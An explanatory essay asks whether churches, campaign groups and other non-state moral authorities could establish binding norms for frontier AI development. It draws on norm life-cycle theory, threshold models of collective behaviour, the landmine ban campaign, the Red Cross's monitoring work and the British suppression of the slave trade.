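# Can non-state moral authorities create binding norms for frontier AI development?

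## What norms, moral authorities and binding rules are

Churches, scientific societies, humanitarian organisations and campaign groups command no police or courts, but some of their past campaigns led to rules that states, companies and professions obey. For example, the Geneva Conventions require military commanders to protect captured medical staff, whom commanders once treated as spoils of war. Similar organisations now ask for limits on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. Whether they could win limits that are obeyed depends partly on facts about AI and partly on an older question of how a demand that nobody can enforce becomes a rule that nearly everybody follows. Most of the vocabulary for discussing that question comes from the study of international relations.

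### Norms

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. "Identity" here means something like a role, such as soldier, doctor, liberal state or AI developer. The group concerned also has to share the standard. Finnemore points out in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (2017) that the US government did not create a norm just by condemning commercial cyber espionage. A norm began to take shape only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on.

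A principle states a goal without specifying who must do what. Finnemore's example is the claim that information ought to be free. "AI should benefit everyone" would be another, and governments and companies can easily endorse it because it assigns no duty to anyone. A norm links a particular kind of actor to particular conduct, so others can hold that actor to account. This makes norms more useful than principles but harder to agree on.

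Norms also involve a moral judgment that practical rules lack. In *The socialization of international human rights norms into domestic practices*, Risse and Sikkink use the political scientist James Fearon's distinction between rules, which have the form "Do X to get Y", and norms, which have the form "Good people do X". People follow norms partly so that others will think well of them and partly so that they can think well of themselves. "Good" here means what the group judges to be good, and the group may be badly mistaken. Slaveholders and many others thought slavery was appropriate, and Finnemore and Sikkink argue that it could not have existed without that belief.

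Researchers can't observe a norm directly, any more than they can observe an interest or a feeling of threat, but they can observe people expressing disapproval, giving praise and making excuses. When a violator feels obliged to justify itself, that is evidence that a norm exists. Finnemore and Sikkink's example is the American position on landmines in the 1990s. The United States went on using mines in South Korea, and its officials explained at some length why they had to. They would not have needed to explain this without an emerging norm against mines.

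This is why the two authors keep the existence of a norm separate from compliance with it. They want to know whether norms change behaviour, and a definition that included the behaviour would assume the answer. The separation also helps distinguish a broken norm from an absent one. If an AI company broke a safety promise and then published a long defence, it would have breached an existing norm. If it saw no need to comment and nobody asked, there would probably be no such norm.

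The test has limits. An excuse shows that the speaker expects the audience to hold the standard, but the speaker may not care about it at all. The strongest norms are also rarely discussed, because nobody considers breaking them. Silence can therefore mean either that a norm is absent or that people take it for granted, and only the reaction to an actual breach will show which. Many norms fall between these extremes, and a norm can be strong in one region and weak in another.

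### Norm entrepreneurs and moral authorities

A norm entrepreneur is a person or organisation that tries to persuade others to adopt a new norm. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, is the standard example. What he saw at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross and to press for the first Geneva Convention. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that protecting the wounded was compatible with winning. Companies and governments can also be norm entrepreneurs, and their motives need not be idealistic. Finnemore counts technology firms, the United Nations and the US government among those who promote norms for cyberspace.

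A moral authority is an actor whose judgments others heed because of its standing rather than its power to punish or pay them. The World Bank also promotes norms, but a poor country may listen to it because it wants another loan. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that networks of campaign groups facing powerful states can rarely use coercion and have to persuade. Moral authorities are often also norm entrepreneurs, meaning actors who promote new norms, but a respected academy of sciences that keeps quiet is only a moral authority. An unknown activist with a petition is a norm entrepreneur who has no moral authority yet.

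Standing of this kind can come from an office, as a pope's does from the day of his election, whatever people thought of him before. It can also come from expertise. In the clean-up of the Mediterranean, which the political scientist Peter Haas studied, ecologists persuaded governments to set up new agencies and staff them with like-minded ecologists, which helped their norms prevail over rival ones. The Red Cross draws much of its standing from impartiality, since it asks for the same protection for the wounded of every army. Finnemore gives a similar reason for the success of the campaign against landmines, whose leaders did not seem to be pursuing a geopolitical agenda.

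Sacrifice is another source of moral authority. British suffragettes chained themselves to fences, refused to pay taxes and went on hunger strike. Finnemore and Sikkink note that such deliberately "inappropriate" acts can be powerful tools, especially when they lead to punishment or social exclusion. This is plausibly because observers find it hard to suspect a hunger striker of self-interest. Victims can have similar standing. Finnemore suggests that Estonia may speak with particular legitimacy on some cyber norms because it suffered a wave of cyber attacks in 2007.

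An actor can have a lot of one of these and little of another. A researcher who builds frontier models knows more about them than a bishop does, but if an AI company pays her, her audience may discount what she says.

### The Holy See

The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church under the pope, is hard to classify as a non-state actor because it is both a religious authority and a subject of international law. This legal status means that it can hold rights and duties under international law, join treaties and exchange ambassadors. As of January 2026, 184 states had diplomatic relations with it, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Informative Note on the diplomatic relations of the Holy See* (2026).

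History suggests that this status does not depend on Vatican City, the small territory in Rome that the pope rules. Italy annexed Rome in 1870, and for almost sixty years the popes had no sovereign territory, yet the number of diplomats accredited to the Holy See rose from sixteen to twenty-seven. In the *Lateran Treaty of 1929*, which Cardinal Pietro Gasparri and Benito Mussolini signed, Italy recognised the Holy See's sovereignty in international matters as "an inherent attribute". The treaty also created Vatican City to guarantee the Holy See's independence. The Holy See undertook to stay out of "temporal rivalries" between states unless the parties jointly appealed to it, but reserved the right to exercise "its moral and spiritual power" in any event. Lawyers still disagree about how to classify the resulting arrangement.

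The Holy See has been a permanent observer at the United Nations since 1964. The Holy See Mission in New York says the Holy See chose this status, mainly to stay neutral in political disputes. The UN General Assembly's *Participation of the Holy See in the work of the United Nations* (2004) allows it to speak in the general debate, reply to other speakers, circulate official documents and co-sponsor draft resolutions that mention it, but not to vote or put forward candidates. The Holy See is also a party to the Geneva Conventions and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and a member of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

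When Pope Leo XIV addresses AI in an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, the letter creates no legal duty for any government. The Holy See, the office he leads, could also send a delegation to a treaty conference and sign the outcome, whereas campaign groups can only lobby there. But the Holy See has no AI industry to regulate and its signature alone would restrain no developer, so on AI it has to rely on persuasion, as campaign groups do.

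### Two senses of "binding"

A rule is legally binding when it creates a duty with legal consequences, such as a fine, a court order or a claim by another party to a treaty. It is socially binding when breaking it would have serious consequences or be unthinkable, even without any law. The two often go together, and people tend to assume they must.

A state can accept a legal rule without sharing the belief behind it. Finnemore's example is Saudi Arabia, which has joined the UN convention against discrimination towards women and so accepted legal duties under it. States can also attach reservations to treaties, which exclude or modify particular obligations, and some governments refuse to carry out what they have agreed to. Law and social norms can also differ within countries. Copyright law forbids much file sharing, but lawyers who try to enforce it face a social norm that file sharing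 is acceptable.

Programmers, by contrast, share firm expectations about what counts as good software, but Finnemore notes that many such norms have little or no legal standing. A programmer who ignores them may lose the respect of colleagues without breaking any law.

A norm can also start as a social expectation and gain legal force later. When the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, the delegates noted that it was not a binding treaty. The two main treaties that embody its principles entered into force in 1976. Risse, Sikkink and their co-authors studied eleven countries and found many cases in which leaders apparently changed some of their conduct because they cared what other leaders thought of them. That is social pressure, but treaty law was also in force by the later decades, and it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

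Campaigners usually want a norm to be both legally and socially binding. A law spells out who must do what and puts the state's power behind it, but it works only as well as the courts and officials who apply it. An AI statute that every developer quietly evaded would be legally binding but have no social force. A norm can also be socially binding without a statute, as it would be if engineers everywhere refused to build a certain kind of AI system.

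### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the career of a successful norm into emergence, cascade and internalization. Different people drive each stage, for different reasons.

| Stage | Main actors | Motives | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working through an organisation | Empathy, altruism, belief in the idea | Persuasion |
| Cascade | States that have already adopted the norm, international organisations, campaign networks | Among new adopters: legitimacy, conformity, esteem | Socialization: praise, censure and imitation, sometimes with material incentives |
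| Internalization | Professions and officials | Hardly any conscious motive; people take the norm for granted | Professional training, repetition, habit |

A norm moves from emergence to cascade at a tipping point, when enough governments have adopted it that staying out looks odd. Until then, governments usually adopt it because people at home demand it. Afterwards, it spreads mainly by imitation and peer pressure, even with little or no demand at home. By the third stage, people no longer debate the norm, just as few people today discuss whether women should vote.

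Most emergent norms probably never get past the first stage. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote in 1998 that "many" fail to reach a tipping point, and Finnemore went a little further in 2017, writing that failure "may even be the dominant outcome". Neither text gives a count, which would be hard to make because campaigns that fail early leave no treaties and attract few historians. Even large, energetic movements can fail to reach a tipping point, as did the powerful international movement against alcohol, built by many of the same people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage.

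Finnemore and Sikkink developed their life cycle by generalizing from existing research, much of it on norms that had succeeded, such as those against slavery and apartheid. The life cycle therefore describes the route successful norms have taken, but it does not show how likely a new norm is to succeed.

### Frontier AI and the three conditions

A frontier AI model is a computer program that its developers train on enormous amounts of text, code and other data, using large numbers of specialised chips. Such models can write, program and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The chips and expertise cost so much that only a few organisations can compete. In late 2026 three American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are ahead of Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot. A norm about frontier AI would therefore apply first to a few companies and the governments with power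 over them. Some campaigners want red lines, which are outright bans on specific AI behaviours or uses. Others want nobody to build superintelligence, which is AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Research on earlier campaigns suggests three conditions that help an emerging norm succeed. Scholars proposed them as hypotheses about international norms, mostly those for states, and none is a proven requirement.

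1. The harm is clear. Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argue that norms travel especially well across cultures when they protect vulnerable or innocent people from bodily harm, above all when the causal chain between the act and the injury is short. (They make the same claim for norms of legal equality, which accounts for women's suffrage.) Their argument might explain why norms against smoking gained force once people learned what second-hand smoke does to bystanders. Richard Price, who studied the taboo on chemical weapons, doubts that the nature of the harm decides the matter. In his view chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons that remain lawful.

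2. Campaigners can identify the violators. This condition comes from work on naming them in public. Risse and Sikkink argue that lasting improvements in human rights depend on networks of activists who put the offending governments on the international agenda. The Red Cross has long collected and publicised information about breaches of the laws of war. Such pressure needs an address. Finnemore draws here on Michelle Jurkovich, who has examined how blame becomes diffuse in campaigns against hunger.

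3. Governments are willing to lead, and the ones that matter most come along. Norm entrepreneurs usually need a state champion, a government that carries their demand into diplomacy and recruits others. They also need what Finnemore and Sikkink call critical states, those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. For the first Geneva Convention these included France and Britain. Agreement need not be unanimous, and the norm against landmines spread although the United States refused to join the treaty. Which states are critical varies with the issue, and a country that neither made nor used mines was not critical to banning them.

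## How a new norm wins enough states to spread

### Framing and grafting

A campaign usually begins by renaming something people already know about. Researchers who study social movements call this framing, which means choosing words and images to tell an audience what kind of problem it faces and who should deal with it. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the campaign against cutting girls' genitals. Campaigners won little support while they called the practice "female circumcision", because many people think well of male circumcision. They won far more once they called it mutilation and presented it as violence against women.

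Renaming the practice also tied an unfamiliar demand to human rights norms that governments had already accepted. Scholars call this grafting, and it means campaigners don't have to win the whole moral argument again. Richard Price thinks the taboo on chemical weapons lasted partly because people associated them with poison, which states had already prohibited. But these links are seldom obvious, and opponents can propose others. For example, a campaigner can graft by comparing a frontier AI model to an untested drug, and a developer can do so by comparing it to the printing press.

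### An organisation and a first few governments

Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, which Finnemore and Sikkink call a platform. Some build their own, as the founders of Greenpeace did. Others work inside an existing body such as the World Bank, where established habits can get in the way. The bank's economists resisted norms about fighting poverty and meeting basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits, and so could not defend the projects as good economics. A purpose-built organisation avoids this problem but lacks the bank's leverage.

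The first governments to adopt a norm need not be powerful. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first countries to give women the vote. Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later, although several of the movement's best-known leaders were British or American.

### Why adoption tips

Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged in 1998 that nobody had a theory of why norms tip or a way to predict when they will. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) supplies at least part of such a theory. It examines choices whose advantages and drawbacks depend on how many other people have already made them. His main example is joining a riot, where the police are less likely to catch any one rioter if the crowd is large.

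A person's threshold is the number of others who must join a riot before she does. In a hypothetical crowd of 100, one person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts the riot by breaking a window, and the person with threshold 1 then joins. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 have joined.

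Now suppose the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2. The person whose threshold is 0 still breaks the window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters. Raising the crowd's average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51 has reduced the number of rioters from 100 to 1.

Granovetter put this in a general form. Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower, and let r(t) be the share that has joined by step t. The share that has joined one step later is then

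r(t+1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r, meaning that the people who have joined are exactly those whom a crowd of that size can draw in.

The result also holds without an artificial gap in the sequence. Granovetter considered crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12, his formula gives a riot that stalls at about 4 people out of 100. If it is 13, nearly everyone joins, because the slightly more varied crowd has a few more people with low thresholds, enough to keep the riot growing.

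Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people wanted from what the group did, and this seems true of norms too. When a campaign fails, most governments may have been willing to follow but had no one to follow. In the extreme case, several AI companies might each be ready to accept a limit as soon as one rival did, yet all carry on without a limit because none would go first. A norm that spreads worldwide may have many adherents who would never have chosen it on their own. The model takes thresholds as given, but norm entrepreneurs spend much of their effort trying to lower them. Recruiting a state champion fills a gap near the bottom of the range of thresholds.

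### An experiment with committed minorities

Evidence that a small, determined group can change the norms of a larger one long came from formal models and observation, and estimates of the necessary size ranged from 10 to 40 per cent. Centola, Becker and colleagues tested the idea directly in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018).

The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. A pair earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Participants could see only their own partner's choices, yet every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then introduced confederates who kept proposing a different name, and varied the share of confederates in the group.

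In five groups the confederates made up at most 21 per cent. All five minorities failed, and by the final round only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants, on average, were using the new name. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, and a majority switched in every one. In one matched pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

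The threshold in this experiment lay between 21 and 25 per cent. Centola and colleagues warn that the figure is not universal. In their model, it rises with the number of past encounters people take into account, but stays well below half.

There are also good reasons not to apply the experiment's result to governments. The participants had no financial stake in which name won, only in matching their partners, whereas a government that gives up a weapon may care a great deal about the outcome. The confederates never wavered, but governments sometimes do. Everyone in the experiment also counted equally, which is not true of states. I would still expect that wherever people gain by doing what others do, including among governments, a new norm can look hopeless when its support is just below the threshold.

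### The one-third estimate and women's suffrage

Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm rarely reaches a tipping point before about one-third of all states have adopted it. That share includes every adopter, even lukewarm ones, so it measures something different from the 25 per cent in the experiment.

Women's suffrage is one of their two main examples. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, an early American meeting on women's rights, it took 82 years for 20 states to give women the vote. Those were about a third of the states that existed in 1930. Some 48 more followed in the next 20 years, about ten times the earlier rate.

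The size of the increase in the adoption rate depends on the starting year. New Zealand was the first country to adopt women's suffrage, in 1893. Counting from 1890, an average of one state adopted it every two years before the tipping point, and the rate rose about fivefold afterward. Some of the later adopters were also new states, which had no old electoral law to defend.

A change in why states adopt a norm is better evidence of tipping. Before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations. Afterwards, countries did so without such pressure. Granovetter's model predicts this, since late joiners act only because many others have.

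The one-third figure is still a rough guide, since researchers read it off successful norms after they knew where the curve had turned upwards.

### Praise and censure among states

Once a norm has begun to spread, praise and criticism from other governments help it spread further. Finnemore and Sikkink think this works partly because citizens judge their own government by what other countries say about it. They also suggest that leaders seek conformity and esteem, citing psychology experiments in which people say things that are plainly wrong rather than contradict a group. They concede, however, that it is hard to generalise from individuals to states.

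If esteem matters, governments that are unsure of their standing should be the most receptive to new norms. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the political scientist Amy Gurowitz, who argued that Japan was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees because Japan felt less secure about its position as a political leader.

Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, argues that praise matters more than shaming or imitation when a norm is new. In her account of the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions (weapons that scatter many small bombs), the early adopters wanted to be leaders, and campaigners praised them for it. Her argument is plausible, because it is hard to shame a government for ignoring a standard that few others have accepted. Petrova also argues that these norms spread partly because the great powers opposed them. With the great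 powers absent, smaller countries may have had more room to lead.

### The campaign against landmines

Anti-personnel landmines went from lawful to widely prohibited in a few years. *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford 2000) notes that as late as 1994 all states agreed that mines were legal. Red Cross objections in the 1970s had led to a 1980 protocol, but its restrictions were minimal. Meanwhile, armies in long civil wars were laying cheap mines where civilians lived and farmed.

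In 1992 a group of non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which Jody Williams coordinated. Its leading figures came from organisations such as Human Rights Watch and the Mines Advisory Group, a British mine-clearing charity. By late 1999 it had more than 1,400 member organisations in about ninety countries, including religious, medical and development groups.

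The campaign framed mines as a humanitarian problem rather than a military one. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, describes how campaigners moved such questions from closed discussions among commanders and arms-control diplomats into public debate. The humanitarian framing gave standing to doctors, refugee workers and clergy, who could speak with authority about amputees but had little standing to argue about defending a border.

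The Red Cross supplied much of the evidence. Its hospitals needed 103.2 units of blood for every 100 mine injuries, compared with 44.9 for every 100 wounded patients overall. Campaigners introduced survivors to journalists and parliamentary committees, and showed that mines went on injuring people long after the fighting stopped. Mike Croll, a historian of landmines who opposed the ban, thought the campaign exaggerated the scale of the problem, but even he called mines one of the most insidious weapons ever developed. Rutherford found that governments opposed to the ban did not seriously dispute the humanitarian case.

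Campaigners then based their demand on the existing laws of war. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to weigh the expected military gain against the harm to civilians. Campaigners argued that nobody can do this for a mine, which may explode years later under someone the commander never saw. They also argued that mines are indiscriminate, but this was easier to contest. Robert Sherman, an American arms-control official, replied that shells and bombs can't distinguish a child from a soldier either.

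#### Leaving the consensus talks

The United States was an early leader. In 1992 the Senate passed Senator Patrick Leahy's ban on mine exports, and it extended the ban the next year by 100 votes to none. In 1994 President Clinton told the United Nations that a ban was needed. Belgium became the first state to outlaw mines completely in its domestic law in March 1995.

International talks were much slower. Governments were discussing mines under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a ban. Russia, India, China and the United States all said they still needed mines. On 22 April 1996, when it was clear that these talks would not produce a ban, Canada let it be known that it would call a separate meeting of governments that wanted one. (Supporters of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons also bypassed the consensus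 forums.)

Canadian campaigners had lobbied the foreign ministry since 1993, and some had sat on Canada's delegations to the consensus talks. Lloyd Axworthy, the foreign minister, became the campaign's main state champion. When his government invited participants to the first conference, held in Ottawa in October 1996, it asked them to commit to the earliest possible treaty. Governments that did not want a ban could attend as observers but could no longer veto one.

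Petrova has counted the supporting states at each stage:

| Date | States | Form of support |
|---|---|---|
| August 1994 | 4 | Statement or policy in favour of a ban |
| October 1995 | 21 | Statement or policy in favour of a ban |
| March 1996 | 26 | Statement or policy in favour of a ban |
| April 1996 | 34 | Statement or policy in favour of a ban |
| October 1996 | 50 | Full participation in the Ottawa conference |
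| June 1997 | 97 | Endorsement of a declaration in Brussels |
| December 1997 | 122 | Signature of the treaty |

Support grew by little more than one state a month until March 1996, and by four or five a month between April 1996 and June 1997. The comparison is rough because the form of support changed during this period.

Finnemore and Sikkink place the tipping point for the landmine ban about a year later than Petrova does. They count 60 supporters by May 1997, roughly a third of all states, and date the cascade from then. Petrova places the tipping point at Canada's decision to leave the consensus talks, when only 29 states, or 15 per cent, had called for an immediate ban. She finds a similar level of support in the campaign against cluster munitions, where about 30 states supported an international instrument when Norway announced separate negotiations in November 2006. If she is right,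 a government with a credible plan for a treaty may be able to start the cascade before a third of states support the norm.

#### Britain, France and the signing

Several influential governments changed sides in 1997. South Africa was a major producer of mines and had used them heavily in neighbouring countries, but in February it announced an immediate ban. Many of its new leaders knew the campaigners from the struggle against apartheid. Its defence minister told Rutherford that he had also been swayed by an open letter in the *New York Times*, in which General Norman Schwarzkopf and other retired American commanders supported a ban. Other African governments soon followed.

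Britain had been among the strongest opponents of a landmine ban. In January 1997 Diana, Princess of Wales, visited Angola with the British Red Cross and called for a ban, and one government official called her a "loose cannon". Labour won the election in May after promising a ban. The new government at first kept a right to use mines in exceptional circumstances, then dropped it under pressure from campaigners. Rutherford gives Diana much of the credit, but the change of government probably mattered at least as much. France also came to support a ban in mid-1997. Both countries produced mines, which made them critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. Britain's reversal also left the United States more isolated among its allies.

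American negotiators joined the talks only in September, at the final drafting conference in Oslo. They asked for an exception for Korea, a delay before the treaty took effect and a right to withdraw in a national emergency, among other changes. The conference refused, and the United States stayed out. In October the campaign and Williams won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Governments signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997. Finnemore and Sikkink mistakenly write that 124 states "ratified" it that month. The United Nations' official treaty record, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, lists 123 signatures by the end of December but only three ratifications, by Canada, Ireland and Mauritius. Signing shows that a state intends to join, and ratifying makes the treaty legally binding on it. The Holy See signed on 4 December and ratified in February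 1998, after only four other parties. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999 and now has more than 160 parties, although five European states gave notice in 2025 that they would leave.

### Whether the campaign caused the ban

Price's 1998 study of the campaign, *Reversing the Gun Sights*, credits campaigners with changing what governments regarded as acceptable. In Rutherford's summary, they made mine use illegitimate by moving authority over the question away from states. Grafting and graphic images of injured people were both central to Price's account. Rutherford similarly argues that campaigners first made governments pay attention to mines and then changed how governments thought about them. He had testified at Leahy's Senate hearing on mines in 1994, so he was not a detached observer.

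Realists offer a rival explanation, that states follow norms only when it suits their interests. On this view, governments gave up mines because mines do not win wars. Support for the treaty did tend to be lower where security fears were greater. Rutherford reports that 71 per cent of states in the Middle East opposed it, compared with less than 7 per cent in the Americas, where tensions were lower. Public support was not enough to make Russia or India sign, although 83 per cent of Russians and 82 per cent of Indians wanted their country to do so in a 1996 Gallup poll.

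Realists have more trouble explaining the timing. Mines did not become much less useful between 1994 and 1997, yet the number of states supporting a ban rose from 4 to 122. British officials defended mines as militarily necessary in early 1997, but Britain renounced them within months without any obvious change in the threats it faced.

The two explanations also overlap, because campaigners worked to persuade governments that mines had little military value. In March 1996 the Red Cross published a study, endorsed by serving and retired commanders from nine countries, which concluded that the humanitarian harm far outweighed the military benefit. The campaign argued that mines were not useful enough to justify the harm, though it never claimed they were useless. Governments that expected to lose little from a ban could accept this argument most easily. The campaign probably explains why a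 ban came about in the 1990s, but low military value helps explain why so many states were willing to join and why those that still relied on mines stayed out.

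## How a norm becomes taken for granted, and how it is lost

Internalization turns an agreement between governments into a routine for the people who have to follow it, most of whom had no part in the negotiations. An army doctor who treats a badly wounded enemy before a lightly wounded comrade may never have read the Geneva Conventions. She does it because she learned to sort patients by medical need, and because her colleagues would be shocked if she did anything else.

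### From agreement to habit

Domestic law is often the first step, because treaties mainly bind states, while soldiers and company directors answer to national courts. Law can also change how an act looks to others. Finnemore and Sikkink point to the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who examined how gentlemen in the American South stopped duelling. A simple ban was weak, because a man who declined a challenge for fear of prison looked like a coward. Lessig thought barring duellists from public office was cleverer, because a gentleman could then decline out of a duty to remain available for public service, which his peers also considered honourable.

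Few soldiers read statutes, so armies put the rules into manuals. In 1863, during the American Civil War, the Union army issued a code of conduct drafted by Francis Lieber, a law professor, and several European governments later wrote their own manuals. A manual gives a lieutenant orders he can follow, and his superiors can punish him for ignoring them.

Training can establish a norm more deeply, by making it part of what a job is. Finnemore and Sikkink distinguish regulative norms, which constrain behaviour, from constitutive norms, which create new kinds of actor or activity. The first Geneva Convention contained both, since it prohibited attacks on ambulances and also created the neutral medic, with a recognised emblem and a special status on the battlefield. A medic who abandons enemy wounded therefore breaks a rule and also fails to do what defines his role.

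After that, a norm becomes taken for granted largely through repetition. Officials who have followed a procedure for years seldom reconsider whether it is justified, and some of them owe their jobs to it. Habits form only if people follow the procedure, so someone has to monitor whether they do.

### The Red Cross as teacher and monitor

The founders of the Red Cross campaigned for a treaty and won it, but soon found that armies had not learned to obey it. France and Prussia had both joined the first Geneva Convention before they went to war in 1870, but many French soldiers, and even some of their doctors, did not know what it required. Each side accused the other of firing on ambulances and misusing the red cross emblem.

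Gustave Moynier, the committee's president, responded in 1872 by proposing an international court to try violations. No government took up the idea, so he put more effort into instruction. In 1880 the Institute of International Law offered governments a manual on the laws of land warfare, written mainly by Moynier, as a basis for their own rules.

Governments gradually took over the teaching. The revised Geneva Convention of 1906 required them to instruct their troops in its provisions and to make them known to the public. The conventions of 1949 went further, requiring states to include the subject in military training and to make the gravest breaches crimes under their own law. Governments took on this work partly at the urging of a small private committee in Geneva, which could not have trained the world's armies itself.

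The committee began monitoring months before the first convention. In early 1864, it sent one delegate to each side of the war between Prussia and Denmark to see how the armies treated their wounded. During the First World War, it kept a vast card index of prisoners and sent delegates to inspect the camps. Since 1949, its delegates have had a treaty right to visit prisoners of war and talk to them without witnesses.

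The committee normally reports what it finds on these visits to the detaining government in private, since a government that expected a public denunciation might keep the delegates out. This policy can have very serious consequences. In October 1942 the committee considered a public appeal that would have touched on the deportations in Europe and decided against it. The organisation has since acknowledged its silence as a failure.

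The same war also showed the limits of training when leaders reject a norm. Germany broadly applied the prisoner-of-war convention to captured British and American soldiers. It refused to apply it to Soviet soldiers, on the pretext that the Soviet Union had not joined, and about three million of them died. German officers knew the rules, but their government ordered them to ignore those rules for Soviet prisoners. It regarded these prisoners as racial inferiors and had less fear of reprisals against German prisoners.

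### Conscience and force in the ending of the slave trade

The abolition of the Atlantic slave trade, often cited as proof of what moral conviction can do, also suggests that conviction alone is not enough, because British opinion turned against slavery long before British policy did. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), write that by the mid-eighteenth century most Britons had long considered slavery immoral. After a court case in 1772, hardly anyone tried to defend it on principle. Yet until the early 1780s there was no significant constituency for acting against slavery overseas.

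#### How campaigners won the Act of 1807

The Quakers, a small Protestant sect, petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783. They could not sit in Parliament because their faith forbade them to swear the required oaths. When campaigners set up a committee in London in 1787, nine of its twelve founders were Quakers, but they relied on evangelical members of the Church of England to carry the cause into politics. William Wilberforce led the campaign in the House of Commons. Thomas Clarkson, a founder of the committee, collected evidence from sailors in the slaving ports.

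By 1792 Parliament had received more than 500 petitions, and the Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords stalled. War with revolutionary France then made any popular campaign look dangerous, and Kaufmann and Pape conclude that the movement's French connections did it more harm than good. Several further motions failed before 1806, when Parliament banned the supply of slaves to recently captured colonies, a step supporters could present as a war measure. The complete ban passed the Commons in 1807 by 283 votes to 16.

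Kaufmann and Pape explain the breakthrough mainly by domestic politics. The aristocratic elite thought it could improve its tarnished legitimacy by giving the campaigners what they wanted. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of bargain a "saintly logroll", in which a mainstream faction adopts the demand of moral activists because it needs their support. Something similar happened in 1832, when Dissenters, the Protestants outside the established Church, supplied the decisive margin for a Whig victory. They could then demand the emancipation of the slaves in Britain's colonies, which Parliament enacted the next year.

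The campaigners' own motives were also less universal than the story usually suggests. In this account, Dissenters saw slavery as one part of a corrupt order that included the planters, the aristocracy and the church hierarchy, and they feared that God would punish England for tolerating it. That helps explain why they accepted real losses for the sake of people thousands of miles away. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers petitioned against the trade in 1789 although they expected to lose exports to Africa. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that concern for foreigners is almost never strong enough on its own to make a society accept such large losses. They admit that theirs is the only clear case of its kind, which makes the general lesson hard to test.

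#### Sixty years of suppression

The slave trade continued after Britain withdrew, even though British ships had carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805. British campaigners had expected other countries to follow, but slavers switched to other flags, and from 1811 to 1850 they still took an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade. Switching flags was an easy way to evade the ban because, under international law, the British navy could not search another country's merchant ships in peacetime without that country's consent.

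Britain tried to buy or extract that consent, one government at a time, and sometimes acted without it. Parliament authorised searches of Portuguese ships in 1839 and Brazilian ones in 1845. The policy contributed to a war scare with the United States in 1841 and led to a short war against Brazil in 1850. At the peak, around 1850, more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol, according to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025). In total, the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, far fewer than the slavers shipped in an average decade.

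The slave trade ended when the main buyers closed their markets. France freed its slaves in 1848, Brazil began to enforce a ban on imports in 1850, and Cuba did so in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the Brazilian and Cuban decisions to British coercion and credit direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of the trade. Naval power therefore seems to have achieved more by pressuring governments than by catching ships.

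About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease. Kaufmann and Pape also estimate its economic cost to Britain:

| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Share of national income, yearly average (%) |
|---|---|
| Naval, legal and diplomatic work | 0.05 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Loss of the slave trade itself and of the business of supplying it | 0.55 |
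| Fewer goods sold to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Fewer goods sold to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Loss of business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for consumers in Britain | 0.24 |
| Total as published | 1.78 |

The separate items actually add up to 1.95 per cent. The gap equals the entry for goods sold to West Africa, so that entry may overlap with another one. Most of the total is also an estimate of the business Britain would have kept if it had not abolished the trade, which nobody can measure exactly. Even so, the patrols and the diplomacy were cheap, and nearly all of the cost came from giving up a profitable trade and slave labour while competitors kept both. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent in 1850.

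In 1846 Parliament weakened its stand against slavery by ending the tariff protection for sugar from British colonies, which let slave-grown sugar from Cuba and Brazil compete on equal terms. But in 1850 it defeated a motion to withdraw the African squadron. Kaufmann and Pape suggest that by then habit and national prestige may have helped sustain the policy, along with the votes of the Dissenters. Foreign resistance may even have made the British more determined, as people came to feel that the country had to show the world it was right.

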